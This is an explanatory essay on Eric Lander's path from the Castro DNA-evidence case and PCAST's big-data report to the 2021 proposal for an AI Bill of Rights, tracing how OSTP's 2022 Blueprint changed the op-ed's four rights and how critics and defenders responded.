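# Eric Lander and the proposal for an AI Bill of Rights

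## Eric Lander's path to the White House and his work there on data and AI

In October 2021 Eric Lander, President Biden's science adviser, and Alondra Nelson, his deputy for science and society, called for a "bill of rights" to protect Americans from harmful uses of artificial intelligence. The proposal appeared in Wired magazine as *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (2021). Their office published the resulting Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding white paper, on 4 October 2022, eight months after Lander resigned.

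Lander came to AI policy by way of mathematics, economics and genetics. His mother brought him up in Brooklyn, in a neighbourhood without scientists. In *Eric S. Lander Opening Remarks* (2021), his statement to the Senate committee weighing his nomination, he said he would never have become a scientist without New York's public science high schools. He took a doctorate at Oxford in algebraic coding theory, decided that pure mathematics was too "monastic" a life, taught managerial economics at Harvard Business School, and largely taught himself genetics. In 1990 he founded a genome centre at the Whitehead Institute and MIT. It became one of the leading laboratories in the Human Genome Project, the 13-year public effort to read the complete human genetic code. He then became founding director of the Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

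Little of that concerns AI. The part of his career that bears most closely on the bill of rights is a murder case.

### People v. Castro

On 5 February 1987 someone stabbed Vilma Ponce and her two-year-old daughter to death in their Bronx apartment building. Ponce was 20 and seven months pregnant. Detectives noticed what looked like blood on the wristwatch of a neighbour, Jose Castro, who told them it was his own. A commercial laboratory, Lifecodes, compared DNA from the watch with Ponce's and declared a match. It estimated that roughly 1 in 100 million Hispanic people would share the pattern, according to *DNA as Evidence* (1990), a chapter in a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's technology research agency.

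To calculate such a number, the laboratory cuts the DNA into fragments, sorts them by length, and makes an X-ray image in which a few highly variable fragments show up as bands. If the bands from two samples line up, the laboratory declares a match. It then looks up how common each band is in a reference population and multiplies the frequencies, so a few fairly unusual bands can produce a probability of one in many millions. A jury hears only the final number. In 1988, few jurors or lawyers knew enough to ask whether the bands really lined up or whether multiplying the frequencies was legitimate.

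Castro's lawyers, Barry Scheck and Peter Neufeld, could not frame them either. In November 1988 they went to a meeting on DNA evidence at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, where they cornered Lander during a coffee break and asked him to look at their X-ray films. The Marshall Project's *This Scientist Helped Free the Innocent Using DNA* (2021) describes him holding the images up to a window and finding that the bands did not line up. He called the evidence "schmutz". He was one of several scientists the lawyers consulted there. Another was Richard Roberts, an expert witness for the prosecution (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 2017). Lander joined the defence, refused payment, and coached the lawyers on how to cross-examine.

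The hearing on whether a jury could see the evidence lasted 12 weeks and filled about 5,000 pages. The New York Supreme Court's opinion, *144 Misc. 2d 956* (1989), records some of Lander's objections. Lifecodes had tested the sex of the person whose blood was on the watch without both a known male and a known female sample for comparison, so nobody could tell whether the test had worked. Lander, Roberts and another expert also insisted that a laboratory must use the same rule when it declares a match and when it counts how many people in the database share the pattern, which Lifecodes had not done. This matters because if a laboratory is generous in calling two bands the same but strict in counting who else has that band, a coincidental match will seem much less likely than it is.

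After testifying, four of the expert witnesses, from both sides, took the unusual step of meeting without the lawyers and wrote a two-page statement calling the scientific evidence inadequate. The Marshall Project credits Lander with bringing them together. The judge did not accept the statement as evidence, but the defence recalled two of the prosecution's scientists, who now testified that a key test was inconclusive.

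Judge Gerald Sheindlin accepted that DNA identification rested on sound theory and that reliable techniques existed. But he also asked whether this laboratory had applied those techniques properly to these samples, and he found that it had not done so for the claimed match. He let prosecutors use the DNA to show that the blood was not Castro's, which contradicted what Castro had told the detectives, but not to show that it was Ponce's.

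Castro pleaded guilty to the murders late in 1989, but Lander had shown that DNA matching, as a leading laboratory then practised it, could produce a confident match that the data did not support, and so could implicate an innocent person. He complained at the time that laboratories diagnosing strep throat had to meet higher standards than laboratories whose results could put a defendant on death row. He never opposed the technology itself, and during the hearing he acknowledged that DNA identification could be giving reliable results within about six months. He later served on a National Research Council panel that issued a report on forensic DNA in 1992. BioWorld (1994) reported that he and a former opponent from the FBI had written in Nature that the dispute was over. Scheck and Neufeld later founded the Innocence Project, which has used DNA to help free hundreds of wrongly convicted people,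 and Lander joined its board.

The DNA case resembles the problem that the AI proposal addressed. A facial recognition system also reports a match that the suspect cannot easily check. Sheindlin asked whether a particular laboratory had done a particular test properly, which is close to the audit that Lander and Nelson later wanted for AI systems. The link is an inference, however. In his Senate remarks, Lander spoke of the DNA case and promised to tackle "algorithmic bias", but he did not connect the two, and the op-ed does not mention DNA.

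### Big data and the limits of consent

Lander's first sustained work on data policy came under President Obama. From 2009 to 2017 he co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts who advise the president. A 2016 PCAST report criticized courtroom claims to match bite marks and shoe prints, directly continuing his forensic work. *Big Data and Privacy*, which PCAST published in 2014, is more relevant to AI.

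In January 2014, Obama asked his counselor John Podesta to review big data and privacy, and PCAST took on the technological side. Its job was to judge which kinds of policy were technically feasible, not to choose specific privacy rules. Computer scientists Susan Graham of Berkeley and William Press of the University of Texas led the working group. Lander was an ordinary member, but he shares responsibility for the report's conclusions because he signed the letter sending it to Obama as PCAST co-chair.

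PCAST sharply criticized "notice and consent", in which an app displays its terms and the user clicks to agree. It wrote that only in a fantasy world do people read these notices and understand them. The provider has lawyers for this implicit negotiation, while the user gives it a few seconds of attention, an imbalance PCAST called a kind of market failure. A user who consents to one company's terms normally isn't told when that company passes the data to another. The most valuable uses of large data sets are often ones nobody foresaw when the user clicked, so the user could not have understood them. Consent puts the burden of protection on the individual, which PCAST described as "exactly the opposite of what is usually meant by a 'right.'"

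Its alternative was to let people pick a privacy profile from an organisation they trusted, such as the American Civil Liberties Union or Consumer Reports. That organisation would read apps' privacy notices closely and vet the apps against the profile, and the companies would have to conform to it.

The larger recommendation was to regulate the use of data more than its collection. PCAST reasoned that nobody can know when data is collected what it will reveal, because that may depend on combining it with other data or on an algorithm not yet invented. Removing names does not solve this problem. PCAST cited an experiment in which researchers combined profiles from a public genetics project with voter rolls and searched attached documents for hidden names; 84 to 97 percent of the names they produced were correct. Deleting data is little better, because copies are widespread. Harm happens at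 an identifiable point, when a business or an agency acts on the result of an analysis, for example by refusing someone insurance or a job. PCAST thought that regulators should focus on that point and write rules about outcomes, leaving the technical means open.

A person whom an algorithm has turned down may never learn that it was involved. To address this, PCAST proposed tagging data with its origin and permitted uses, logging every access, and backing the system with civil or criminal penalties. It expected technical safeguards to fail without such penalties. It also wanted ways for people to correct errors, and financial redress in serious cases. All of this requires law, and a lot of technical infrastructure that in 2014 existed mainly in intelligence agencies and a few large firms.

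The group's members included Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, and Craig Mundie, a senior adviser at Microsoft who had just published an article in Foreign Affairs arguing for controlling the use of data rather than its collection. Companies that gather vast amounts of personal data have good reason to like a rule that leaves collection mostly alone. The technical argument is strong regardless of who made it, but it is weaker as a complete policy because some people object to being watched at home or at work even if no one ever acts on the recording. Lander and Nelson's 2021 proposal included freedom from pervasive surveillance, which goes further towards limiting collection than PCAST had.

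The 2014 report also assessed the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which the Obama administration had set out in 2012 for commercial data, with principles such as individual control, transparency and security. PCAST endorsed the principles but argued that several would not work as written. Where consumers could not realistically exercise a right, it said, the government should turn that right into a duty on the company. Seven years before the op-ed, Lander had therefore put his name to an analysis of how a technological bill of rights can fail in practice.

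### What the science office could do

Biden made Lander his science adviser in January 2021 and nominated him to direct the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Scientific American's *Biden's New Science Adviser Talks COVID, Spying, and More* noted that Biden was the first president to raise the post to the Cabinet. The Senate confirmed Lander on 28 May after a months-long process. During that process, critics raised a history he had written of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which they said slighted two women who later won the Nobel Prize for their work on it. He took office on 2 June.

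OSTP has very little regulatory power, even when its director has a Cabinet seat and the access to the president that comes with it. Congress created the office in 1976 to advise the president and to lead work across agencies on science policy and budgets. It can convene experts, ask the public for evidence, publish principles and press other parts of government to adopt them, but it cannot write binding rules for companies or fine a firm whose hiring software discriminates.

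At a Stanford conference in late 2021, Lander said he wanted an enforceable AI bill of rights and suggested enforcing it through government purchasing, new laws or litigation, TechTarget's *Biden's top science advisor working on AI bill of rights* (2021) reported. OSTP could not provide any of these by itself. Lander also asked the audience for help, giving them "homework" to suggest which rights the document should contain and how to make them technically feasible and enforceable.

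### What Congress had ordered and what Lander began

Lander's name also appears in the announcements of two other AI projects, but Congress had already ordered both in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, before Biden took office.

The first was a task force on a proposed National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers shared access to computing power, data, educational tools and user support. OSTP and the National Science Foundation co-chaired the task force, which had equal numbers of members from government, universities and private organisations. The White House announced it on 10 June 2021, eight days after Lander became director, in *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021). There, Lander defended the project on economic grounds, as an investment in American technological leadership, though the task force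 also had to recommend requirements for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. According to the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023), the task force held 11 public meetings and delivered its final report in January 2023, almost a year after Lander had left.

The other project, a National AI Advisory Committee to advise the president and federal agencies, was even less Lander's own. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* requires the Secretary of Commerce to set it up. The Secretary had to consult several officials, including OSTP's director, the Attorney General and the Secretary of Defense, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Establishes National AI Advisory Committee*. Lander contributed a supportive statement to the launch.

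Of the AI work that OSTP announced in these months, the bill of rights most plainly reflects a choice by the office's leaders. Lander and Nelson presented it as their own office's project, and on the day the op-ed appeared they opened a public request for information on biometric technologies, which identify people or infer their moods and traits from bodily data. Both signed the op-ed, but they did not say in it whose idea the project was.

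### Resignation and later work

Lander ran OSTP for less than nine months. On 7 February 2022 Politico reported on a White House investigation into his treatment of staff, in which 14 current and former employees accused him of bullying and demeaning subordinates. He had apologised to his staff three days earlier for how he had spoken to colleagues. He resigned the day the story appeared and left on 18 February. Nelson became acting director, and drafting of the Blueprint continued under her.

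In March 2022 Politico published a second story, about Eric Schmidt, who had by then left Google. It described his financial support for many OSTP employees, which created the appearance of a conflict of interest. This was a concern for the AI work because a technology billionaire was helping to pay people in the office that was drafting principles for the technology industry. The appearance of a conflict is not evidence that the money changed the text.

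Lander returned to his professorships at MIT and Harvard and to the Broad Institute in 2023. That year he also started Science for America, a nonprofit that backs ambitious research in areas such as fusion and cancer. He later became the founding chief executive of Pacific Fusion, a fusion energy company. The sources consulted contain no statement by him about AI between 2023 and 2026.

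## The case Lander and Nelson made, and what the Blueprint kept of it

The op-ed is short, and much of it lists things that had already gone wrong. Lander and Nelson started with data. A machine-learning system picks up whatever patterns are in the examples its developers give it, so its faults depend on those examples. Lander and Nelson gave several kinds of cases without separating them.

Some systems fail because their data leave people out. A virtual assistant trained on too few Southern speakers will not understand a Southern accent, and a facial recognition system with the same flaw can lead police to arrest the wrong person. Other systems fail because their data accurately record prejudice. A hiring tool that learns the features of a company's existing staff can reject well-qualified women programmers. A mortgage algorithm can infer that certain zip codes correlate with race and poverty,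 and so perpetuate decades of housing discrimination.

Sometimes the developers chose the wrong thing to predict. Lander and Nelson mentioned systems that recommend medical support for the groups that use hospitals most, which are not always the groups that need help most. A year later, OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) described a widely used algorithm that estimated each patient's future need from past medical costs. Black patients generally have less access to care, so they had lower costs than equally ill white patients, and the algorithm ranked them as less in need.

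These problems need different remedies. More data will help with accents but does little for the hiring tool, because a larger sample of biased hiring decisions is still biased. In the hospital case, the fix was to predict something else, such as active chronic conditions.

Lander and Nelson thought that many of these failures in the United States were unintentional. They blamed developers who used unsuitable data, did not audit their systems comprehensively, and involved too narrow a range of people to spot problems before launch or to cancel products that could not be fixed. Competition makes it tempting to cut corners, but they argued that the country should not accept that excuse from AI developers, just as it does not accept it from the makers of drugs, cars, children's toys or medical devices.

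Lander and Nelson did not say which of these industries they had in mind as a model, and the industries work under different rules. A drug company needs government approval before it sells a new drug, while an American carmaker certifies its own cars and faces a recall if it was wrong. In one respect, though, the case for testing is stronger for algorithms than for toys, because bias is harder to notice than a broken toy. A rejected job applicant sees only one rejection, and finding the bias requires comparing thousands of them, which usually takes access that only the company or an auditor has.

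The last step of the argument gave the proposal its name. Soon after ratifying the Constitution, Americans adopted a Bill of Rights to restrain the powerful government they had just created. Now, Lander and Nelson wrote, they needed one "to guard against the powerful technologies we have created." They offered four candidates for discussion:

- a right to know when AI is influencing a decision that affects one's civil rights or liberties, and how;
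- freedom from AI that nobody has carefully audited for accuracy, bias and representative training data;
- freedom from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance at home, in the community and at work;
- a right to meaningful recourse when an algorithm does harm.

The federal government could protect these rights by refusing to buy products that violated them, requiring its contractors to use technology that complied, or adopting new laws and regulations to fill gaps. States could do the same. Purchasing was the most practical option for a White House office to push, since the executive branch can change much of what it buys without waiting for Congress.

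### Lander at Stanford

At a Stanford conference in November 2021, Lander said the proposal needed "teeth". He also raised difficulties that the op-ed had passed over, including that consent to the use of data could be layered and that fairness has competing definitions. He said OSTP had chosen to concentrate on systems whose decisions benefit or harm people.

Fairness is hard to achieve partly because of arithmetic. In an invented example, a lender's algorithm scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 100 would default; in group B, 200 would. The algorithm rejects 80 percent of the future defaulters in each group, and half of the people it rejects in each group would have defaulted. By those two measures it treats the groups alike. But it also rejects 80 of the 900 good borrowers in group A, about 9 percent, and 160 of the 800 in group B, or 20 percent, so a creditworthy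 person in group B is more than twice as likely to be turned away.

When default rates differ, no imperfect system can equalise all three measures at once. So an auditor cannot certify a system as "unbiased", as the op-ed's second right requires, until somebody decides which measure to use.

### The biometrics consultation

OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Public and Private Sector Uses* (2021) was about biometric technologies. It said that attention and legislation had so far focused on facial recognition used to identify people, while a growing number of systems were inferring things about them, such as whether a job candidate is trustworthy, whether a student is paying attention, or whether someone's typing suggests a medical condition. OSTP asked for evidence on uses, scientific validation, security, harms, benefits and governance. Anyone could send up to ten pages by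 15 January 2022.

OSTP asked the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, to summarise the responses. *Synopsis of Responses to OSTP's Request for Information* (Olszewski, Van Pay and colleagues, 2022) covers 130 written submissions, totalling more than 1,000 pages. Industry sent 47 of them (36 percent), non-profits and advocacy groups 38 (29 percent), and academics 26 (20 percent). The rest came from unaffiliated people, government bodies and one labour union. The institute also ran two online listening sessions in November 2021, where people could speak for two minutes at a time. Of the 225 people who attended, 53 spoke. Industry sent the most people, 71, but only 10 of them spoke, compared with 28 of the 54 from advocacy groups.

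Among respondents, vendors and civil liberties groups alike thought informed consent was important. Respondents widely supported validating systems as people actually use them, operators included, and writing rules for particular uses instead of whole technologies. They also distinguished verification, where a system checks one face against one stored profile (as when a phone unlocks), from identification, where it searches a database for an unknown face. Identification produces many more errors. Respondents consistently reported that inferring emotion or character from a face, a voice or a walk lacks a reliable scientific foundation.

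The respondents disagreed about what to do. Some wanted bans on emotion detection, on mass surveillance or on all police use of biometrics. Others argued that bans stifle innovation and get in the way of sensible regulation, and some organisations asked that there be no outside oversight or audits. The two sides cited the same tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Some respondents concluded from them that the best facial recognition algorithms are up to 99.97 percent accurate, with negligible differences between demographic groups. Others concluded that quality varies enormously and that the poorest algorithms do much worse on women, children, the elderly, and Black, Asian and Native American faces. Both conclusions can be true because they describe different algorithms, so a police department needs to know which one it has bought.

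Olszewski and colleagues made clear that they took every statement at face value, and the respondents were self-selected. The synopsis is a useful guide to the dispute but weak evidence of how often biometric systems cause harm.

Besides the consultation, OSTP co-hosted six panel discussions with outside organisations, on subjects from criminal justice to health care, and met companies and advocates privately. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised OSTP for 15 months and helped write the Blueprint, told Justin Hendrix in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) about meeting a group of high school activists and trying out draft ideas on federal agencies to see whether they made sense in practice. He said it took time to get everyone in government comfortable with the text.

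### What the Blueprint contains

The Blueprint sets out five principles:

- Safe and effective systems: developers should test a system before release, monitor it afterwards, and be prepared to withdraw it.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections: a system should not, without justification, treat people worse because of race, sex, disability or another protected trait, and companies should test for this.
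- Data privacy: companies should collect only the data they strictly need and seek permission in a form people can understand, and communities should be free from unchecked surveillance.
- Notice and explanation: people should know that an automated system is in use, and why it produced an outcome that affects them.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people should be able to opt out "where appropriate", and to reach a person who can put mistakes right.

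The principles take up only a few of the 73 pages. Most of the rest is a "technical companion" for organisations that want to apply them. For each principle, it gives cases of harm, detailed expectations, and examples of laws or practices that already do something similar. Under the safety principle, for instance, a company should test its system in conditions as close as possible to those of real use, and compare the results with those of the procedure the system will replace. If human staff currently make the decisions, the algorithm has to perform at least as well as they do.

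OSTP avoided defining AI. The Blueprint instead applies to any automated system that could "meaningfully impact" people's rights, their access to critical resources and services, or their opportunities in areas such as housing, credit, education and jobs. It could therefore cover a spreadsheet formula and might not cover an advanced image generator. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that this was deliberate, because companies call logistic regression, a simple statistical technique, AI when they want to sell it and something else when they don't want to talk about it. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution said in the same conversation that the models behind mortgage approvals and property appraisals are often much simpler than what people picture as AI, but enormously consequential.

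This replaces the difficulty of defining "AI" with that of defining "meaningfully". OSTP supplied a long appendix of examples, including credit scoring, tenant screening and predictive policing, but set no threshold for what counts as meaningful.

The Blueprint describes itself in its opening pages as a "non-binding" white paper that "does not constitute U.S. government policy". It changes no statute or regulation, requires nothing of agencies or companies, and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. OSTP could hardly have made it binding. Venkatasubramanian said the office's staff could not even talk to regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission without lawyers present.

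The same pages make exceptions for the police and the security services. Giving people notice "may not be appropriate" where it would expose police sources or methods. National security and defence agencies are to follow their own existing AI principles, which the Blueprint can inform "where feasible". These exceptions fit poorly with the op-ed's historical argument, because the police are the part of government that the original Bill of Rights restrains most directly.

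Venkatasubramanian named law enforcement as a field with many known concerns and very little governance. One of his examples, software that tries to identify individuals from a mixture of several people's DNA, would have been familiar to Lander. Investigators often use such software well before a case reaches a courtroom, so it doesn't get the scrutiny that Lifecodes faced in the Castro hearing.

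### From four rights to five principles

All four of the op-ed's candidates survive in some form, and most of them grew.

The Blueprint broadened the right to know. Lander and Nelson had tied it to decisions affecting civil rights and civil liberties, whereas the Blueprint also covers decisions affecting opportunities and services, even when the algorithm was only one of several inputs. It also calls for explanations that accurately reflect the factors that led to the decision.

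OSTP split the freedom from unaudited AI into two principles, one about whether a system works and one about whether it discriminates. The Blueprint keeps the idea of testing before sale and the possibility of abandoning a product. It also recommends that companies give independent evaluators, including journalists and researchers, access to their systems. The Blueprint makes limited progress on Lander's problem of competing definitions of fairness. Companies should use a broad set of fairness measures, compare several models and choose the one with the least adverse impact, but OSTP did not settle which measure should take priority when they conflict.

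The Blueprint's treatment of surveillance is more mixed. It changed the op-ed's "pervasive" surveillance to "unchecked" surveillance, which sounds weaker because a company can put checks on surveillance and still continue it. The technical companion is stricter and rules out continuous monitoring in workplaces, public schools and public accommodations. OSTP also built a full privacy principle around this right, which limits data collection and makes consent lapse when the use changes, the time runs out or the data pass to someone else. OSTP did not adopt the calls to ban emotion detection or police facial recognition.

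The Blueprint turned the op-ed's right to recourse into a right to deal with a human being, and added a chance to opt out before any harm occurs. After a mistake, the human reviewer should be able to reverse the decision and undo its consequences. The Blueprint does not provide for compensation or give people a new way to sue.

The largest loss is enforcement. The Blueprint neither bars agencies from buying products that fall short nor sets requirements for contractors. OSTP acknowledged that some of the protections would need new laws but took no position on any bill. The wording also changed, from "your right to know" in Lander and Nelson's proposal to "you should know" in the Blueprint. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) similarly described protections to which everyone "should be entitled". The CHRO Association, in *White House Issues "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* (2022), interpreted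 the word "blueprint" as a step back from the original call.

### A refused mortgage

If an algorithm rejects a woman's mortgage application partly because of her zip code, her case falls within the Blueprint's scope, since its list of opportunities includes both housing and credit.

Under the safety principle, the lender should have tested the algorithm before using it and compared it with its human loan officers. The lender should also be able to justify each piece of data the algorithm uses. OSTP did not accept a historical connection as sufficient proof of relevance, so the lender could not justify using zip codes just by showing that they correlated with past defaults.

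Under the discrimination principle, the lender should also check whether the zip code correlates with race, which would make it a proxy for a trait the lender should not use. If it does, the lender should remove it or look for a substitute, or at least make sure it does not carry undue weight. If applicants from some groups still fare worse, the lender should record the disparity and its reasons for continuing to use the system.

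The Blueprint's privacy principle applies because personal finance is one of its "sensitive domains". The lender should use her financial data only for what the loan strictly requires, unless she agrees to more. If she agreed to share her job history with a previous lender, that consent would not cover this lender. She should be able to see and correct the data, which could matter a lot if the lender refused her because of someone else's unpaid debt.

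She should also learn that an algorithm played a part, which organisations designed and used it, and what counted against her. US law already requires some of this. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders, in certain circumstances, to notify people they refuse and give reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, has said that these requirements still apply when a lender uses an algorithm it doesn't understand.

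Finally, she should be able to ask for a person to consider her application, either at the start, where that is appropriate, or on appeal. The reviewer needs training, including in how to avoid deferring to the machine, and enough authority to make a reversal take effect. The house may sell to another buyer before the review is finished. OSTP wanted reviews to be timely but let the meaning of "timely" depend on the system.

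If the lender ignores all of this, she can rely on the credit and civil rights laws that existed before October 2022, but not on the Blueprint. A source quoted in National Mortgage News' *What the White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights means* called the Blueprint "a tone-setting document", which seems about right for her purposes.

### How much of it is Lander's

Lander's name comes first on the op-ed, but most accounts of the Blueprint credit Nelson, a sociologist whose books include *The Social Life of DNA*. FedScoop's *White House OSTP chief Alondra Nelson to step down* reported that she had led the White House's work on AI, including the Blueprint. The Knight First Amendment Institute's biographical page, *Alondra Nelson*, credits her with leading the team that wrote it. Venkatasubramanian attributed even the op-ed to her alone when he spoke to Hendrix.

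This evidence calls for some caution, because biographies are generous to their subjects and former colleagues had little reason to mention Lander after the way he left. But the dates support the same conclusion. Lander stayed for a little over four months after the op-ed. In that time OSTP held the listening sessions, collected the written responses and began the panels; EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022) dates the panel EPIC co-hosted to November 2021. Four OSTP officials, including Nelson but not Lander, gave the opening welcomes at the six panels. The synopsis of the consultation came out after he left. Nelson then ran the whole office for eight months, according to Axios' *OSTP official Alondra Nelson to step down* (2023).

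Parts of the Blueprint resemble things Lander had said or signed. At Stanford he described a focus on systems that benefit or harm people, which is similar to the Blueprint's test of scope. The Blueprint's distrust of click-through consent and the idea of tagging data both appear in the 2014 PCAST report. These similarities don't prove that he put the ideas there, since at Stanford he was describing a choice his office had made, and privacy specialists had held similar views for years. OSTP itself traced the Blueprint's origins to a 1973 federal report. The Blueprint mostly omits the enforcement Lander had called for. On this evidence, he deserves shared credit for launching the project and giving it a Cabinet member's backing, but the document is mainly the work of Nelson and her team.

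## Objections to the proposal and the replies to them

On 2 November 2021, less than a month after Lander and Nelson's op-ed appeared, Kisselburgh and Rotenberg (2021) wrote in *Next Steps on the U.S. AI Bill of Rights* that they "could not agree more". Lorraine Kisselburgh, a social scientist at Purdue, and Marc Rotenberg, who teaches privacy law at Georgetown, had a stake in the idea because they had helped write the Universal Guidelines for AI in 2018. More than 300 experts endorsed those dozen principles, which Kisselburgh and Rotenberg noted closely resembled what the White House was proposing.

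They also advised OSTP to choose a few clear principles without loopholes, build on earlier frameworks, work with both parties, and move quickly, because the many existing AI ethics statements had done little to curb unfair business practices or government surveillance. OSTP followed about half of this advice. It kept to five principles and linked them to earlier ones, including those in an executive order from Donald Trump's first term. But it added exceptions, took another eleven months, and did not win over the Republicans who took control of the House in January 2023.

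Civil rights groups mostly welcomed the resulting blueprint. Janet Haven, who leads the research institute Data & Society, called it a major step in *How to Read the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Haven, 2022). According to Common Dreams' *Biden Takes 'Important First Step' With AI Bill of Rights Blueprint*, ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union also commended it but wanted no "loopholes or carve-outs", especially for policing and national security.

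### Too weak to change much

Khari Johnson of Wired called the Blueprint "toothless against Big Tech". In the passage Common Dreams quoted, he wrote that it would make a difference only if it influenced what the government buys and uses, or helped people such as parents and workers ask tough questions. It had no power over the companies that do most to shape how AI spreads.

Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* pointed out that companies generally profit from AI's opacity, and concluded that legislation might be the only way to make them respect the rights. A lender that gives up a profitable but unexplainable model while its rivals keep theirs will lose money. The Blueprint neither rewards lenders for giving up such models nor penalizes them for keeping them, so the companies most likely to follow it are the ones that were already careful.

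The name made the disappointment worse, since a bill of rights normally gives people rights they can enforce in court. Even Alex Engler, who defended the document, told Hendrix that the title was probably "a communications error".

Albert Fox Cahn, director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, made the harsher objection that the Blueprint could do damage. He called it a plan for "normalizing and accelerating AI surveillance", according to Gizmodo's *Biden's 'AI Bill of Rights' Sounds Nice, But That's About It*. If the White House lists the conditions under which surveillance is acceptable, a police department can defend its surveillance by meeting them, or claiming to. OSTP asked for "heightened oversight" of surveillance technology, but more than a dozen cities, including Boston and Portland, had already banned public use of systems such as facial recognition. The objection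 carries more weight in places that could pass a ban than in towns with no rules at all, where a list of conditions would be an improvement.

Engler responded to the objection that the proposal had no means of enforcement by saying that "OSTP's work was never going to have teeth." In Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*, he argued that enforcement belonged to the agencies that already regulate lending, housing and hiring, and that this was a good arrangement. For example, software that estimates house prices tends to make larger errors in predominantly Black neighbourhoods, but so do some human appraisers. A housing agency can deal with both, while a general AI law would reach only the software. Agencies can also build technical expertise one problem at a time, whereas the European Union was trying to write consistent rules for elevators, medical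 devices and mortgage approval at once.

This defence works only if the agencies act, and Engler's own evidence was discouraging. In December 2020 the White House budget office had asked agencies how their existing powers applied to AI. Only the Department of Health and Human Services gave a meaningful response. The Environmental Protection Agency suggested that it had no relevant authority, although it had regulated air quality models since 1978. Some agencies that want to act lack authority over the right company. Engler told Hendrix that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination in hiring, can pursue an employer that uses biased software but not the vendor that sold it. He added that the government has no regulatory authority over search engines and online platforms, which largely concedes Johnson's point about Big Tech.

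Engler agreed with the critics about policing. He noted in Lawfare that nobody from law enforcement spoke at the launch, and that OSTP had made its nonbinding principles "especially nonbinding to law enforcement". Brookings called this perhaps the Blueprint's greatest limitation. Engler's general defence does not answer this objection, because agencies are unlikely to enforce principles when the White House has largely excused them from following them.

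### Needless, or bad for business

Other critics thought the Blueprint did too much. Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, called it "an insult to both AI and the Bill of Rights" in a statement included in ITIF's *6 Reactions to the White House's AI Bill of Rights*. He argued that a business that discriminates breaks the law whether it uses a clerk or an algorithm, and that the Fourth Amendment already protects Americans from unreasonable government intrusion.

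OSTP agreed that existing law already required some of the protections. But the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. At the launch briefing, Fabian Rogers, a community advocate from Brooklyn, described how his landlord had tried to install facial recognition at the entrance to a large apartment complex, which would have forced residents to scan their faces to get home. Gizmodo reported that Rogers and other advocates stopped the plan, but he said landlords could still do this far too easily. As Castro said, discrimination law covers algorithms, but the Blueprint's testing and notice principles would help people discover discrimination they could then sue over.

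Castro also accused the White House of vilifying AI as "among the great challenges posed to democracy". This is unfair, because the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy applied those words to the use of technology "in ways that threaten the rights of the American public", and in the next paragraph praised systems that predict storm paths and identify diseases.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), which represents American business, sent OSTP a more detailed complaint two weeks after the launch. It said that the process had lacked openness and that the only formal request for information had been about biometrics. It also thought that the definition of an automated system was far too broad and that OSTP had conflated data privacy with AI. Engler disagreed about privacy because he saw data collection as inseparable from the harm algorithms cause.

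The Chamber also called it "pointless" to give journalists and outside auditors unfiltered access to AI systems when nobody had agreed on standards for auditing them. NIST has acknowledged a lack of consensus on how to measure AI risks. But independent checks can be useful without a common standard. The Blueprint cites an independent study of a program that hundreds of hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study found that the program performed worse than its designer claimed and wore staff out with false alarms.

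Both Castro and the Chamber worried about losing a global race for AI. Venkatasubramanian, one of the Blueprint's drafters, told Hendrix that some people inside government had also asked why the drafters were so negative about technology. He compared the protections to seat belts, which do not make cars worse and let people drive more and faster in safety.

The comparison shows that a safety rule can help a product succeed, but not that these rules would. A seat belt is cheap and much the same in every car, while bias testing and trained staff to hear appeals could be a serious expense for a small company. Castro and Venkatasubramanian both argued from what seemed plausible, without measuring the cost. A document that companies can ignore also seems unlikely to slow them down much, unless it led to binding rules, which Lander had wanted.

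### The quarrel over the NIST framework

The complaint reached Congress in January 2023, about a week before NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that Congress had ordered in 2020. Frank Lucas and James Comer, the new Republican chairmen of the House science and oversight committees, sent 17 questions to Arati Prabhakar, who had become OSTP's director the previous autumn. They wrote that the Blueprint conflicted with the framework on "fundamental issues like defining AI" and on the principles that make a system trustworthy, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP's AI Bill of Rights*.

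Prabhakar replied that the documents were "not contradictory". She pointed out that the Blueprint did not define AI, and that both documents called for protecting intellectual property when outsiders evaluate a system. FedScoop obtained her letter, and its article *White House science adviser defends 'conflicting' AI frameworks released by Biden admin* also quoted Lucas's response that any discrepancy could confuse industry.

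The table compares the final texts, the Blueprint and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

| | Blueprint | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Term defined | "Automated system" | "AI system" |
| What counts | Anything that uses computation to decide, help decide, carry out policy, gather data or otherwise interact with people | An engineered or machine-based system that turns objectives into outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions |
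| Limits on scope | Leaves out background infrastructure such as web hosting, and anything that could not meaningfully affect rights, opportunities or access to services | No test of impact on rights |
| Acceptable level of harm | Protections for everyone affected, in proportion to the harm | Each organisation sets its own, within the law |

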